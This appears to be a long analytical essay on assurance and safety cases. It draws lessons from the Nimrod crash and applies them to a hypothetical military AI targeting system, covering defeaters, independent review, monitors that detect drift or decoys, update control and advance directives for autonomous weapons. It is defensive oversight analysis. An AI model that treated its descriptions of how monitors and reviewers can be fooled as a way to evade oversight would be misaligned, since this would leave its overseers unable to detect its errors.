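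Most of the Nimrod's wreckage disappeared before anyone could study it. BAE Systems responded to the review by saying that the cause would "never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Haddon-Cave had no doubt that a duct carrying very hot air through a bay in the lower fuselage lit the fire. The fuel most probably overflowed from a valve during refuelling, ran back along the outside of the aircraft and seeped into the bay through the joints. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* points out that, on this account, no component failed. The valve and the duct worked as designed, but successive designers had put them too close together.

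The first two columns below follow the manual. The third is an inference about who could have corrected each mistake.

| In the safety case | On the aircraft | Who could have corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| The bay had a system to detect and put out fires. | It had neither. | Anyone who looked inside |
| The duct was in use only while the engines started. | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight for extra air conditioning. | Aircrew |
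| Insulation kept the duct's surface cooler than the air inside it. | The insulation had gaps and was in poor condition in places. | Maintenance staff |
| A fuel coupling would leak about once in a million flying hours. | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988. | Anyone with the leak records |
| Nothing about overflowing fuel reaching the bay | Earlier flights had shown that fuel could leave the valve and re-enter the fuselage. | Anyone who had read the incident reports |

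Simple arithmetic would have exposed the mistake about leaks. At the stated rate, the fleet would have had to fly 30 million hours a year to have 30 leaks, which would take more than 3,400 aircraft flying without a break. Anyone who believed in the fire suppression system, which did not exist, had less reason to ask whether a fire could start.

### How the case passed its checks

*Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a reprint of the review's executive summary, describes failures by three organisations. BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", including the fire hazard from the duct, but gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. The ministry's project team did not read the reports carefully, and later rated the duct hazard "tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any reports.

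The people who flew and maintained the Nimrod could have helped with its safety case. But Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, recalled that very few people at the aircraft's home base knew the safety case existed. Only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site, gave full access to it. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the Nimrod review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

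Haddon-Cave blamed a general assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because much of it dated from before BAE Systems' predecessor fitted the permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989 and before the RAF began to use the aircraft much more heavily in the late 1990s.

We cannot infer from one accident how often safety cases fail, but there are signs that Nimrod was not an isolated case. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has found safety cases that contain assertions instead of arguments, overlook major hazards and deal badly with human factors. An earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash also heard that companies relied too much on outside consultants, and that auditors reviewed paperwork without checking what happened in practice.

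Haddon-Cave nevertheless called safety cases "invaluable" and wanted the ministry to keep them. He recommended shorter cases, written in-house, with a major role for front-line operators and maintainers. He also wanted to call them "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming safety. The new name did not catch on, as the title of the manual shows.

### A conclusion chosen in advance

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. She thinks the problem goes deeper than careless work, because people whose task is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and tend to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't.

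*Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (Ladkin, 2014) describes confirmation bias as a loop in which people believe something, act as if it were true, experience the world accordingly, and then believe it more. The Nimrod team fits this description quite well. They believed the aircraft was safe and treated the safety case as paperwork, and the finished paperwork then seemed to confirm their belief.

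Confirmation bias may also spread to the regulator. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, Andrew Rae summarised Leveson's worry that regulators adopt the outlook of the people who present the evidence when they should be opposing them. Peter Ladkin asked in reply why, in that case, the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs for the US authorities did not suffer badly from the same bias. Another contributor thought the bias was common in every regulatory framework. *Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, rejects some criticisms because they rest on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only write a case at the end of development, but it accepts that confirmation bias is a credible risk.

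The replies show that other methods may be no better, but they don't make a persuasive case more informative. Suppose that 80 of every 100 systems that reach an approver are good enough. If skilled authors can write a persuasive case for 95 per cent of the good systems and 90 per cent of the bad ones, the approver will see 76 persuasive cases for good systems and 18 for bad ones. A persuasive case then raises the chance that the system is good from 80 per cent to only 81. If authors and critics searched for flaws hard enough that only 30 per cent of bad systems still had a persuasive case, the chance would rise to 93 per cent. The value of a persuasive case as evidence therefore depends on whether the people who wrote it would have failed to write one for a bad system.

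### Putting a number on confidence

Researchers have tried for decades to calculate how confident an approver should be in the top claim. Many proposals use Bayesian networks, which calculate the probabilities of larger claims from those assigned to smaller ones. Supporters have usually illustrated their methods with an example that gives a plausible result. This is much weaker evidence than a controlled experiment or a study of past systems, because a method can work on its author's example and give absurd results elsewhere.

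Averaging an assessor's confidence in the separate claims can make a case look persuasive even after its top claim has failed. Suppose an assessor is 95 per cent confident in each of the six claims in the targeting case, then learns that the supposedly independent source is a copy of the software's own image. Confidence in the information claim falls to zero and the top claim fails with it, but the average falls only to 79 per cent.

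Multiplying the six figures avoids that mistake, since a single zero makes the result zero. But if all six are 95 per cent, the product is only 74 per cent. If the author splits each claim into three narrower ones and the assessor gives each of those 95 per cent too, the product falls to 40 per cent, although nobody has learned anything bad about the team. A careful assessor would score the narrower claims higher, but it is hard to know how much higher.

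Published methods are more sophisticated than either rule, but they still depend on the assessor's estimates and cannot assign a probability to a hazard that nobody has listed. Numbers are most useful for parts of the case with relevant data, such as the detection trial. Testers can also use them to find which doubt would change the decision most and decide what to examine next. The approver should be more wary of a single figure for the whole case.

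### Thin evidence that the method works

Nobody has shown that writing assurance cases makes systems safer than spending the same money on something else would. Habli and colleagues describe the evidence as poor. The main study they found relied on a literature review and interviews with practitioners, and they call reports of successful projects little more than detailed anecdotes. One contributor to the mailing-list discussion gave such an anecdote, saying that a safety case had been a clear way to communicate with a rail authority after a three-year project.

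The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* describes a "paperwork culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but spend little time making it safe. Some critics would prefer detailed standards for each industry instead.

Weak evidence for assurance cases does not show that they fail. As Habli and colleagues point out, most other safety activities lack good evidence too, because serious accidents are rare and companies seldom share data. All three work at the University of York, where much of the method originated, which makes their admission that it lacks good evidence more credible. They want researchers to explain step by step how an assurance case is supposed to improve safety, and then compare that explanation with rival ones.

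Habli and colleagues sketch a study of aircraft software that would compare a structured safety case, a detailed hazard log, and the records that aviation software standards already require. Researchers would first find out whether each approach helped engineers understand how software failures contribute to hazards. They would then count safety events caused by software over five years. One plausible result is that a more rigorous argument would make little difference to a familiar wheel-braking system but would help with software that steers an unmanned aircraft along the ground. If so, the method may be most useful for new kinds of human–machine team. Habli and colleagues doubt that industry would pay for the full study and think observing real projects is more practical.

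### How AI developers use safety cases

Developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models have recently adopted the term "safety case". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety frameworks, and that the UK's AI Security Institute has made them a research priority. The paper argues that this work borrows the name and reputation of safety cases but leaves out much of the established method.

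Feakins and colleagues object mainly to the timing of AI developers' safety cases, which tend to argue, shortly before release, that tests have found no dangerous behaviour. Aircraft makers also test their products, but they justify an aircraft's safety mainly by the engineering decisions they made throughout its design. The researchers want AI safety cases to cover earlier decisions too, such as changes to training that limit a model's ability to help with chemical or biological weapons. They also criticise a template that links evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, without an argument explaining why the evidence is enough.

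Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a more basic objection. He thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risks throughout development. This answers Greenblatt only if developers write proper safety cases, and even an established industry can fail to do so, as it did with Nimrod's expensive, legal-looking one.

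Feakins and colleagues are right that AI developers can't rely on the record of aviation or nuclear power if they don't use those industries' methods. But following the methods more closely would not guarantee good results, because an earlier paper co-written by Habli found little evidence for them. The complaint about timing also applies to military software built on a commercial model. If the supplier won't explain its training decisions, the ministry will have to argue mostly from tests of the finished product.

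### The pressure to approve

Approvers may see the flaws in a case and still sign it. While the Nimrod case was in preparation, the ministry's logistics organisation was trying to cut costs by 20 per cent in five years. Haddon-Cave thought that the cuts and constant reorganisation distracted staff from airworthiness. Delays to the Nimrod's replacement also kept the old aircraft in service. Without those delays, XV230 would probably have been retired before September 2006.

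Tim Kelly, who developed Goal Structuring Notation, describes how this pressure affects the argument. If engineers start the safety case after finishing the design, they may discover a serious problem when a redesign would cost too much. They can then restrict how people use the system, which may make it much less useful, or write what Kelly calls an "apologetic safety case", in which they admit that something doesn't quite work and assemble reasons why it is acceptable anyway.

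A headquarters that expects targeting software to replace half its analysts could reassign them before the trial results arrive. If the approver then rejected the software, too few analysts would remain to do the work. The approver would be freer to refuse if the headquarters kept the old method running until the decision, and if the project had agreed in advance which results would lead to refusal.

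### Why judgement is harder to assure than a fuel system

Anyone who doubted the Nimrod case could have opened the bay and looked for the fire suppression system, but a reviewer's judgement cannot be inspected directly. The record of an approval looks the same whether the officer studied the target or barely glanced at it, unless testers have arranged a way to tell the difference.

The consequences can be just as hard to see. Everyone knew that XV230 had crashed, but an attack on the wrong building may look like a success if the weapon lands where the commander aimed it. Suppose that 50 of a team's 1,000 attacks are mistaken, and that later intelligence exposes one mistake in ten. The headquarters will know of only five, so its records will show an error rate of 0.5 per cent instead of the true 5 per cent, and after a few years someone could easily describe the team as "safe anyway".

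People also disagree about what counts as informed judgement. Two competent people can watch the same four-minute review and differ on whether it was careful enough, whereas no one thinks it acceptable for an aircraft to catch fire in normal flight. After a bad trial, an author could therefore keep the claim by weakening the definition of "informed", but changing a definition could not have made up for the missing fire extinguisher in the aircraft's bay.

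These differences are matters of degree, since the Nimrod's design flaws went unnoticed for decades and seeded-error trials reveal some failures of judgement. Still, a mistaken claim about judgement can go undetected in use for longer than a mistaken claim about a duct, so critics need to work harder to find it before deployment.

### Searching for defeaters

Authors can search for defeaters systematically by asking what would make each branch's claim false, what would make its evidence unreliable, and how the claim could be false even if the evidence is sound. They tend to neglect the last question because nothing in the evidence looks wrong.

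An assurance case might claim that the targeting team rejects at least 95 per cent of wrong nominations because it rejected all 59 errors planted in its trial. A critic then learns that the testers created these errors by altering the software's output but left the second source alone. The second source therefore contradicted the software every time, and a reviewer who opened it could see the mistake.

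The critic then examines 50 wrong nominations that the software produced by itself during an earlier exercise. In ten of them, the second source was misleading too. For example, both sources showed an army-style lorry, and neither showed that an aid agency was using it. In a further test with errors of this kind, reviewers reject only 30 per cent. Even if they catch every other error, the team's overall detection rate is:

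0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 30% = 86%

All 59 results are still correct, but they no longer support the claim, because the trial left out a fifth of the errors the team will meet. If *s* is the share of errors in which both sources mislead, the team can reach 95 per cent only if 1 − 0.7*s* is at least 0.95, so *s* can be at most about 7 per cent. The critic's sample is small, but if the true share were 7 per cent, the chance of finding ten or more such errors among 50 would be only about 0.2 per cent.

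The author can exclude lorries from areas where aid agencies work, give reviewers the agencies' planned movements as another source, or withdraw the claim. If the author adds a source, the testers have to repeat the trial with errors that make both original sources misleading.

Some methods measure progress by counting the defeaters the author has eliminated. This count can be misleading because it depends on how imaginative the search for defeaters was. Before the critic asked how the testers had made the errors, the author could have reported eliminating all 12 known defeaters.

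### Independent challenge

QinetiQ's failure shows that naming an organisation as independent adviser is not enough. Independent critics have to read the case, visit the headquarters and examine the raw evidence, so the project must pay for their time and give them access. They also need to be able to raise objections directly with the approver. If they report only to the project manager, a serious objection may become a vague recommendation for "further work", as happened with many of the Nimrod hazards.

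The Military Aviation Authority repeats Kelly's warning that building a case and criticising one require different skills, and that organisations often neglect the second. Complete outsiders, however, may lack first-hand knowledge of the system. Haddon-Cave complained about consultants who may never have visited the type of aircraft they were writing about. A good team of critics for the targeting case might therefore pair an experienced safety assessor from another organisation with a reviewer who has used the software but will not gain from its approval.

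The approver can estimate how many flaws the critics have missed by using a method that ecologists use to count animals. Two critics read the case separately. One might find 20 flaws and the other 15, with 10 flaws on both lists. The second critic has then found half of the flaws that the first found. If the second critic's 15 flaws are also about half of all the flaws in the case, there are about 30 in total. Together the critics have found 25, so about five remain. The estimate will be too low if both critics notice the same obvious flaws and overlook the same subtle ones, which is another reason to choose people with different backgrounds.

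### Arguing back and recording what remains

A dialectical argument includes the objections to a case along with the author's replies. Under the dialectic extension of Goal Structuring Notation, the critic in the targeting example would attach a challenge to the link between the 59 results and the detection claim. The critic would have to support the challenge with evidence, here the ten nominations in which both sources were misleading. The author could dispute that evidence, and the critic could respond. If the challenge succeeded, the link would be marked as defeated, and everyone could trace which larger claims had lost their support.

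This makes vague criticism and vague replies harder to get away with, but it also makes the diagram bigger. Haddon-Cave has seen diagrams several yards long and warns of "a false comfort in complexity". An author might also answer every challenge with something that only looks like a reply. Someone other than the author should therefore decide whether a reply is good enough.

Reviewers have to understand a case before they can challenge it. Yu and colleagues outline a four-stage review, also devised by Kelly, in which reviewers work out what the argument is, check that the diagram follows the rules of the notation, check that it expresses the argument fully enough to assess, and only then try to defeat the argument. When a case runs to hundreds of pages, reviewers may use up their time on the early stages and comment mainly on presentation.

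Some doubts will remain after all this, and the approver needs to know about them. No system is absolutely safe, so Kelly and John McDermid, also of York, advised that a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled" and show where further action is needed. A useful entry might read: "Reviewers may miss lorries that aid agencies have borrowed. In the last test they missed seven in ten. Colonel Smith has accepted this risk for the northern half of the district, where no agencies work. A month of records from the south would show how common the problem is there." Such entries belong at the front of the case. BAE Systems recorded its open hazards, but its customer signed without knowing how many there were.

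### Language models as reviewers

Software might take over some of the tedious work of reviewing assurance cases. Yu and colleagues turned established review criteria into formal rules, wrote prompts based on them, and asked four language models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) to review cases written in Goal Structuring Notation. The cases came from healthcare, the car industry and computing. They scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, and sorted the models' strengths and mistakes by topic.

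Most of the models produced relatively good reviews, with DeepSeek-R1 doing best, followed by GPT-4.1. But the models sometimes made things up, and some of their comments were too general to help an author improve the case. Yu and colleagues concluded that human reviewers were still needed. Newer models may well do better.

A review can be coherent, useful and informative and still miss the most important flaw, so an approver would also want to know what share of serious flaws a model finds. Researchers could measure this by giving models old safety cases with known faults and counting both the faults they find and the false alarms they raise. The results would depend a lot on what else the models could read. The Nimrod safety case stated clearly, but wrongly, that the bay had a fire suppression system, and a model that saw only the safety case would have had little reason to doubt it. With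 the aircraft's drawings and leak records, the model might have found several of the mistakes in minutes.

Human critics who see a model's list of flaws may stop looking for others, which would be automation bias. They should therefore finish their own list first. The approver could then compare the two lists to estimate how many flaws both had missed, although the estimate would again be too low if the critics and the model tended to miss the same ones.

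## How long an approval stays valid

Critics who look for defeaters before deployment examine the team as it is at that time. Suppose the targeting team passes, and in March the approver authorises daylight use at up to 24 nominations an hour, with a second decision-maker to share the slower procedure used near homes. By September the supplier has updated the software twice, one reviewer has moved to another post, and the enemy has started to build decoys. Nobody has broken a rule, but much of the evidence in the case describes the team as it was before these changes.

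The approval covered a particular model version, crew, mission, tempo and adversary. Each can change separately, and each change weakens different claims.

| What changes | Example | Claim that loses support first |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | An update makes mistakes of a new kind. | Understanding, because reviewers studied the old version's weaknesses |
| Crew | A new reviewer arrives who took no part in the detection trial. | Detection, because the trial measured other people |
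| Mission | The headquarters wants to attack bridges. | Competence, and the claim that each attack will be lawful |
| Tempo | An offensive doubles the number of nominations. | Time |
| Adversary | The enemy parks dummy lorries beside real houses. | Information, because both sources may show the same dummy |

An update can do harm even if it makes the software more accurate. Version 3.2 gets 10 nominations in 100 wrong and the reviewers catch 95 per cent of those, so they pass on one wrong target in every 200 nominations. Suppose version 3.3 gets only five in 100 wrong, but its mistakes are of a kind the reviewers have never seen, and they catch only 70 per cent of them. They would then pass on three wrong targets in every 200 nominations. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, warn for a similar reason against installing an update merely because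 it improves average benchmark scores.

Crews change more slowly, but if reviewers serve for two years and the headquarters staggers their postings evenly, half of those who passed the trial will have left after one year. The quarterly test, which reviewers take without the software, checks whether a newcomer can recognise a target but not whether she notices when the software is wrong.

If the tempo rises above 30 nominations an hour, the most that two reviewers can fully check, the time claim no longer holds. A faster tempo may also weaken the authority claim, since a commander who needs targets for an offensive will have less patience with refusals.

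Of the five, only the adversary changes to defeat the team. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) gives the example of a ground robot that identifies cardboard cut-outs of wheels as a truck with 95 per cent confidence. The confidence figure measures how well the image fits what the model has learned, so it can stay high when the model is wrong. In the critic's test of the targeting team, reviewers caught only 30 per cent of the errors in which both sources were misleading. If decoys raise the share of such errors from 5 to 20 per cent, the team's overall detection rate falls from 96.5 to 86 per cent. The logs would look normal, because reviewers would still be opening the second source and spending four minutes on each check.

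### A tool that changed jobs

The Pentagon's Project Maven began as a tool for analysing video. According to a Perry World House article, operators experimented with it and later used it for targeting. The article calls this "intention creep" and argues that a system whose function has changed may fall outside its original legal assessment and need a new one. Its brief discussion of Maven doesn't say what the first review covered or whether lawyers reviewed the system again, so the example shows that a system's purpose can change after deployment, but not that anyone approved Maven carelessly.

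A change of purpose matters because it changes the consequences of a mistake. If software wrongly marks a vehicle in a video, an analyst searching for vehicles may lose a minute, but if an officer uses the same mark to choose a target, somebody may die. An error rate that was acceptable for the search may be far too high for the attack, even though the software is identical.

The targeting team could drift in the same way. Suppose the approver lets the software mark possible vehicles on a map at night, to help reconnaissance patrols. One night an officer reads a position off that map and passes it to the artillery. The software is still version 3.2 and has nominated no targets, so a monitor that checks only the version and the nominations will miss the change. To notice it, the headquarters has to record where the software's output goes and what people decide with it.

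Contracts may now provide less protection against new uses, because the Pentagon's "any lawful use" policy makes it harder for a supplier to object to them. Control over new uses therefore depends more on the operating limits in the assurance case. Those limits should still leave room for experiments, because operators are often the first to discover what a tool is good for. Operators can experiment freely in exercises, provided that someone must approve a new use before it affects a real attack.

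### Keeping the case current

An approver cannot watch the team every day, so each important assumption needs a monitor. According to Yang and colleagues, a monitor has to specify the assumption, the signal that tests it and how often to check it, the threshold at which the assumption no longer holds, the response and its deadline, and the person with authority to resolve the matter. The examples below show how this might look for three changes to the targeting team, using invented thresholds.

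| | Model update | Higher workload | New type of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumption** | The software is version 3.2. | Reviewers receive at most 24 nominations an hour and check each one fully. | Every nomination is a parked military vehicle or a supply site. |
| **Signal** | A check of the software's files at the start of each shift | An hourly count, and the average length of the last 20 reviews | The target category in the reviewer's note |
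| **Trigger** | Any difference from the approved files | More than 24 in an hour, or an average below three minutes | The first nomination in any other category, such as a bridge |
| **Immediate response** | The software stops nominating targets. | The software holds back new nominations until the queue clears. | The reviewer rejects the nomination and reports it. |
| **Who can lift the restriction** | The approver | The commander, if the rate returns to 24 | The approver, on legal advice |
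| **What to repeat first** | The test of reviewers' understanding, and a detection trial aimed at what changed | Nothing at the old rate; timing and detection trials for any higher one | The competence test, a detection trial for the new type, and the legal review |

Some failures develop too gradually for a single reading to reveal. Reviewers on this team normally reject about one nomination in ten, or 24 in a ten-hour day. If they begin to approve nominations without checking them, rejections might fall to one in 20. An alarm that goes off at 14 or fewer rejections a day would catch that on nearly four days in five. If decisions are independent, it would go off by chance on about one normal day in 60. Rejections might also fall because the software has improved, so the sensible first response to an alarm is to plant a few errors in a training session and see whether the reviewers catch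 them, rather than to shut the system down.

Monitors can fail too. Yang and colleagues mention out-of-date information, badly chosen thresholds and operators who receive too many alerts. If the workload counter stops working, the headquarters should treat the workload assumption as broken until someone repairs the counter.

The approver decides whether to restrict or withdraw an approval by asking, as at the start, whether narrower limits would solve the problem. Yang and colleagues want any reduced mode to have its own explicit boundary, and would let normal work resume only after someone has resolved the problem and renewed the authority to continue. As before the first approval, stopping is practical only if the headquarters keeps enough people who can work without the software.

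**Incident reports** should cover more than accidents. Yang and colleagues would include near misses, human corrections and "unsafe successes", in which a system completes its task by breaking a rule. If a reviewer rejects a shelter only because a colleague happened to mention it, that is a near miss, even though the log records a correct rejection. After an incident, Yang and colleagues advise protecting people first, then preserving the evidence, finding and correcting the causes, and testing the correction before the system returns to service.

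The approver accepted that the team would make some mistakes, so they cannot withdraw approval after every wrong target. It is better to withdraw it when the team makes a kind of mistake that the assurance case did not cover, or makes more mistakes of a known kind than predicted.

**Legal review** needs its own trigger. Perry World House argues that a single review before deployment is not enough for models that keep learning. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, likewise think that an update, retraining or learning in the field should reopen the review if it changes how the system behaves, because the system in use is no longer the one that lawyers examined. An update that teaches the software to nominate bridges as targets would meet that test, but a spelling correction in a menu would not.

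American policy contains parts of this mechanism. A Pentagon instruction on "Accelerated Mission Software" came into force on 8 September 2026. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the department's organisations must monitor performance benchmarks continuously while AI capabilities are in use. Software teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software, which would help an approver trace what an update might affect. Continuous benchmarks will protect the claim about judgement only if some of them measure what people do. The software's accuracy could hold steady for a year while reviewers gradually stopped opening the second source.

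### Authorising actions in advance

Monitoring helps when somebody can respond in time. Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, is concerned with autonomous systems that give people no chance to do so. Some, such as defences against cyberattacks, act too fast for people to follow. Others, such as an underwater vehicle on a long patrol, are so slow that people stop paying attention. A swarm may have too many members for anyone to watch. If the military moves towards AI that starts actions under human monitoring, as its 2026 targeting doctrine foresees, commanders will face this problem more often.

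Her solution is an "advance control directive", modelled on the advance care directives with which patients state what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. Such planning emerged in the 1970s to help people refuse unwanted treatment near the end of life, such as tube feeding. The military version would work roughly as follows:

1. The commander rehearses the mission in simulation with legal, technical and operational experts. They slow fast events down and speed slow ones up until people can reason about them.
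2. The commander decides what the system may do in each situation and what it must not do.
3. The directive records those decisions, along with the system's capabilities, the conditions it needs, the missions it may undertake, the applicable law, and the commander's goals and attitude to risk. It also says who is responsible for what, and covers safety, the recovery of damaged equipment and record-keeping.
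4. Once released, the system compares what it senses with the baseline data in the directive, and takes only the actions the directive authorises.
5. When contact resumes, the commander receives a record of what happened and uses it to plan the next directive.

Devitt argues that if an autonomous weapon is justified, a directive should support its use, so that people can examine the justification and hold someone responsible. She does not argue that any particular autonomous weapon is justified.

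Devitt also acknowledges plenty of evidence that care directives, her medical precedent, fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because patients and doctors rarely manage to discuss everything that might happen and clinical conditions change quickly. Poor information can also invalidate consent. By the same reasoning, she says, a commander who received only the facts that suited someone's agenda would not be acting autonomously enough to bear moral responsibility. She replies that machines, unlike patients, can be limited to a few functions that people can plan for, and cannot change their minds about the agreement.

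That last difference can also be a weakness. In a hospital, a doctor or relative reads the directive and may notice that it does not fit the situation, but a weapon out of contact has nobody to do this. Devitt herself cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed phased plan nearly led the British to disaster. There is also a moral difference. A patient's directive has authority because it concerns the patient's own body, whereas a commander's directive concerns other people's lives. Devitt answers that commanders risk legal responsibility and moral injury. This gives them a reason to take care, but the people near the target still have not consented.

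Blycha and colleagues propose a software version of this idea. The responsible person writes clauses, and a separate program checks each proposed act against them, then allows it, refuses it or refers it to a person. For a weapon, the clauses would fix an area, a period and the permitted types of target. The weapon's authority would lapse outside those limits, even if it had no radio link. Any component that learns from the commander's past decisions could narrow the system's authority but never widen it.

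Blycha and colleagues compare the responsible person to an investor who sets in advance the prices at which to buy and sell shares. Any trade within those settings is fairly attributable to the investor. But a computer can read a share price exactly, and the price is the main thing the investor wanted to know. No sensor can detect whether civilians are inside with the same certainty. Blycha and colleagues also accept that anything the clauses omit remains unconstrained. They have yet to test the proposal empirically, and Devitt's chapter is a philosophical argument rather than a report of a trial.

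#### Whether earlier judgement is still informed

Suppose at eight o'clock a commander authorises a munition to attack a fuel store at any time before noon, provided its camera shows nobody in the yard. At ten a family walks into the yard and the munition holds off. The commander had exercised informed judgement about this change, because she had considered the possibility, the camera could detect it, and she had specified in the directive what the munition should do.

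Now suppose that the family stays away but, as in the earlier fuel-store example, the enemy column takes another road. A camera over the store cannot show the change of route. The operations staff could cancel the attack if they had a radio link, but otherwise it would go ahead on the basis of a judgement about a column that is no longer coming. Devitt's comparison with baseline data would not help, because it can only detect changes in what the system measures.

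Earlier judgement can therefore remain informed about a change if the commander foresaw it and something on the spot can detect it. If she foresaw the change but nothing can detect it, the main protection is an early expiry time, as with the loitering munition. If such a change has a 5 per cent chance of happening each hour, and she will accept at most a 10 per cent chance of acting on an outdated picture, the directive should last about two hours (0.95² ≈ 0.90). A sensor that detected four in five of these changes would reduce the undetected risk to 1 per cent an hour, so the directive could last about ten hours (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90).

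Unforeseen changes are harder to handle. A directive can list permitted targets and forbid all others, which would stop the system from attacking a kind of vehicle that nobody had discussed. But the fuel store stays on the list whatever has happened to the column. An assurance case that relies on a directive should therefore state which facts the commander's judgement depended on, and how the system or its operators would learn that each one had changed. If they would not learn of several such changes, the commander's judgement stopped being informed soon after launch.

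### Whether review is too slow for war

All this checking takes time, and delay can also get people killed. In *Software-Defined Defence*, a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) describe a "lifecycle paradox": armed forces buy some hardware to last for decades, but the software inside it has to change within days. The paper cites the war in Ukraine, where revising software quickly can influence results on the battlefield within months. If the enemy has learned to fool version 3.2, keeping it in service while testers examine its replacement may be more dangerous than deploying the replacement before they finish.

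Repeating every test after every update would be unworkable. The targeting team's detection trial takes about 49 hours of work, or five ten-hour days. If a new version came out each week, the team would spend most of its working time being tested.

Sofia and colleagues favour incremental certification, in which a change to one module reopens only the parts of the assurance argument that depend on that module. For the targeting team, a new map background might require a short check of the display. If an update changes how the software recognises lorries, testers could run both versions overnight on 10,000 old images. If the two disagree on 200, the testers can build the reviewers' next trial around those 200 instead of starting again. They can also run the new version unseen beside the old one for a few days and compare the nominations.

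This reply works well for software with separate parts and recorded links between those parts and the claims. It is weaker for a learned model, because retraining it on lorries may change how it treats buses. Small losses can also add up. If an update passes whenever detection falls by no more than one percentage point, five updates could take the team from 98 to 93 per cent without failing a test. Testers should therefore compare each version with the one the approver originally accepted, as well as with its predecessor. The approach is also not ready for general use. Fortiss, which offers tools for this kind of work, expects a demonstration of incremental certification between 2027 and 2029.

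Harper reports that the Pentagon's September instruction encourages the use of AI to write software faster, but treats the resulting code as "unverified input" and requires a person to approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical or security-critical functions. This modular approach concentrates human attention on critical changes, so it depends on someone recognising which changes are critical. A new sorting order for nominations, for example, may look harmless even though it determines which ones tired reviewers see last. Code approvers also face the same problem as the targeting reviewers. If AI triples the number of changes and the number of approvers stays the same, they have a third as much time for each change.

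Perry World House complains that military AI projects have begun to put speed and scale ahead of legal compliance. It argues that releasing software early and correcting it later is more tolerable for a commercial product than for a system whose errors can kill people. Modular review reduces the work of making careful updates, but it does not remove that difference. A new purpose or an enemy's new deception can affect most of the claims at once, and retesting then cannot be limited to one small module.

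In urgent cases, the approver can limit an approval instead of skipping the review. An update that counters a new decoy might enter service for 72 hours, at half the usual workload and only for vehicles far from homes, while testers finish their work. The approval should then expire automatically. Setting a review date is a weaker safeguard, because reviews can be delayed and the team can keep using the software in the meantime. For example, the Pentagon's deadline for updating Directive 3000.09 passed in September, and in November Blycha and colleagues still found no public evidence of whether it had made the update. If the approval expires, the people who want to keep using the software have to produce the evidence. Someone other than the person who granted the first 72 hours should decide whether to grant more.
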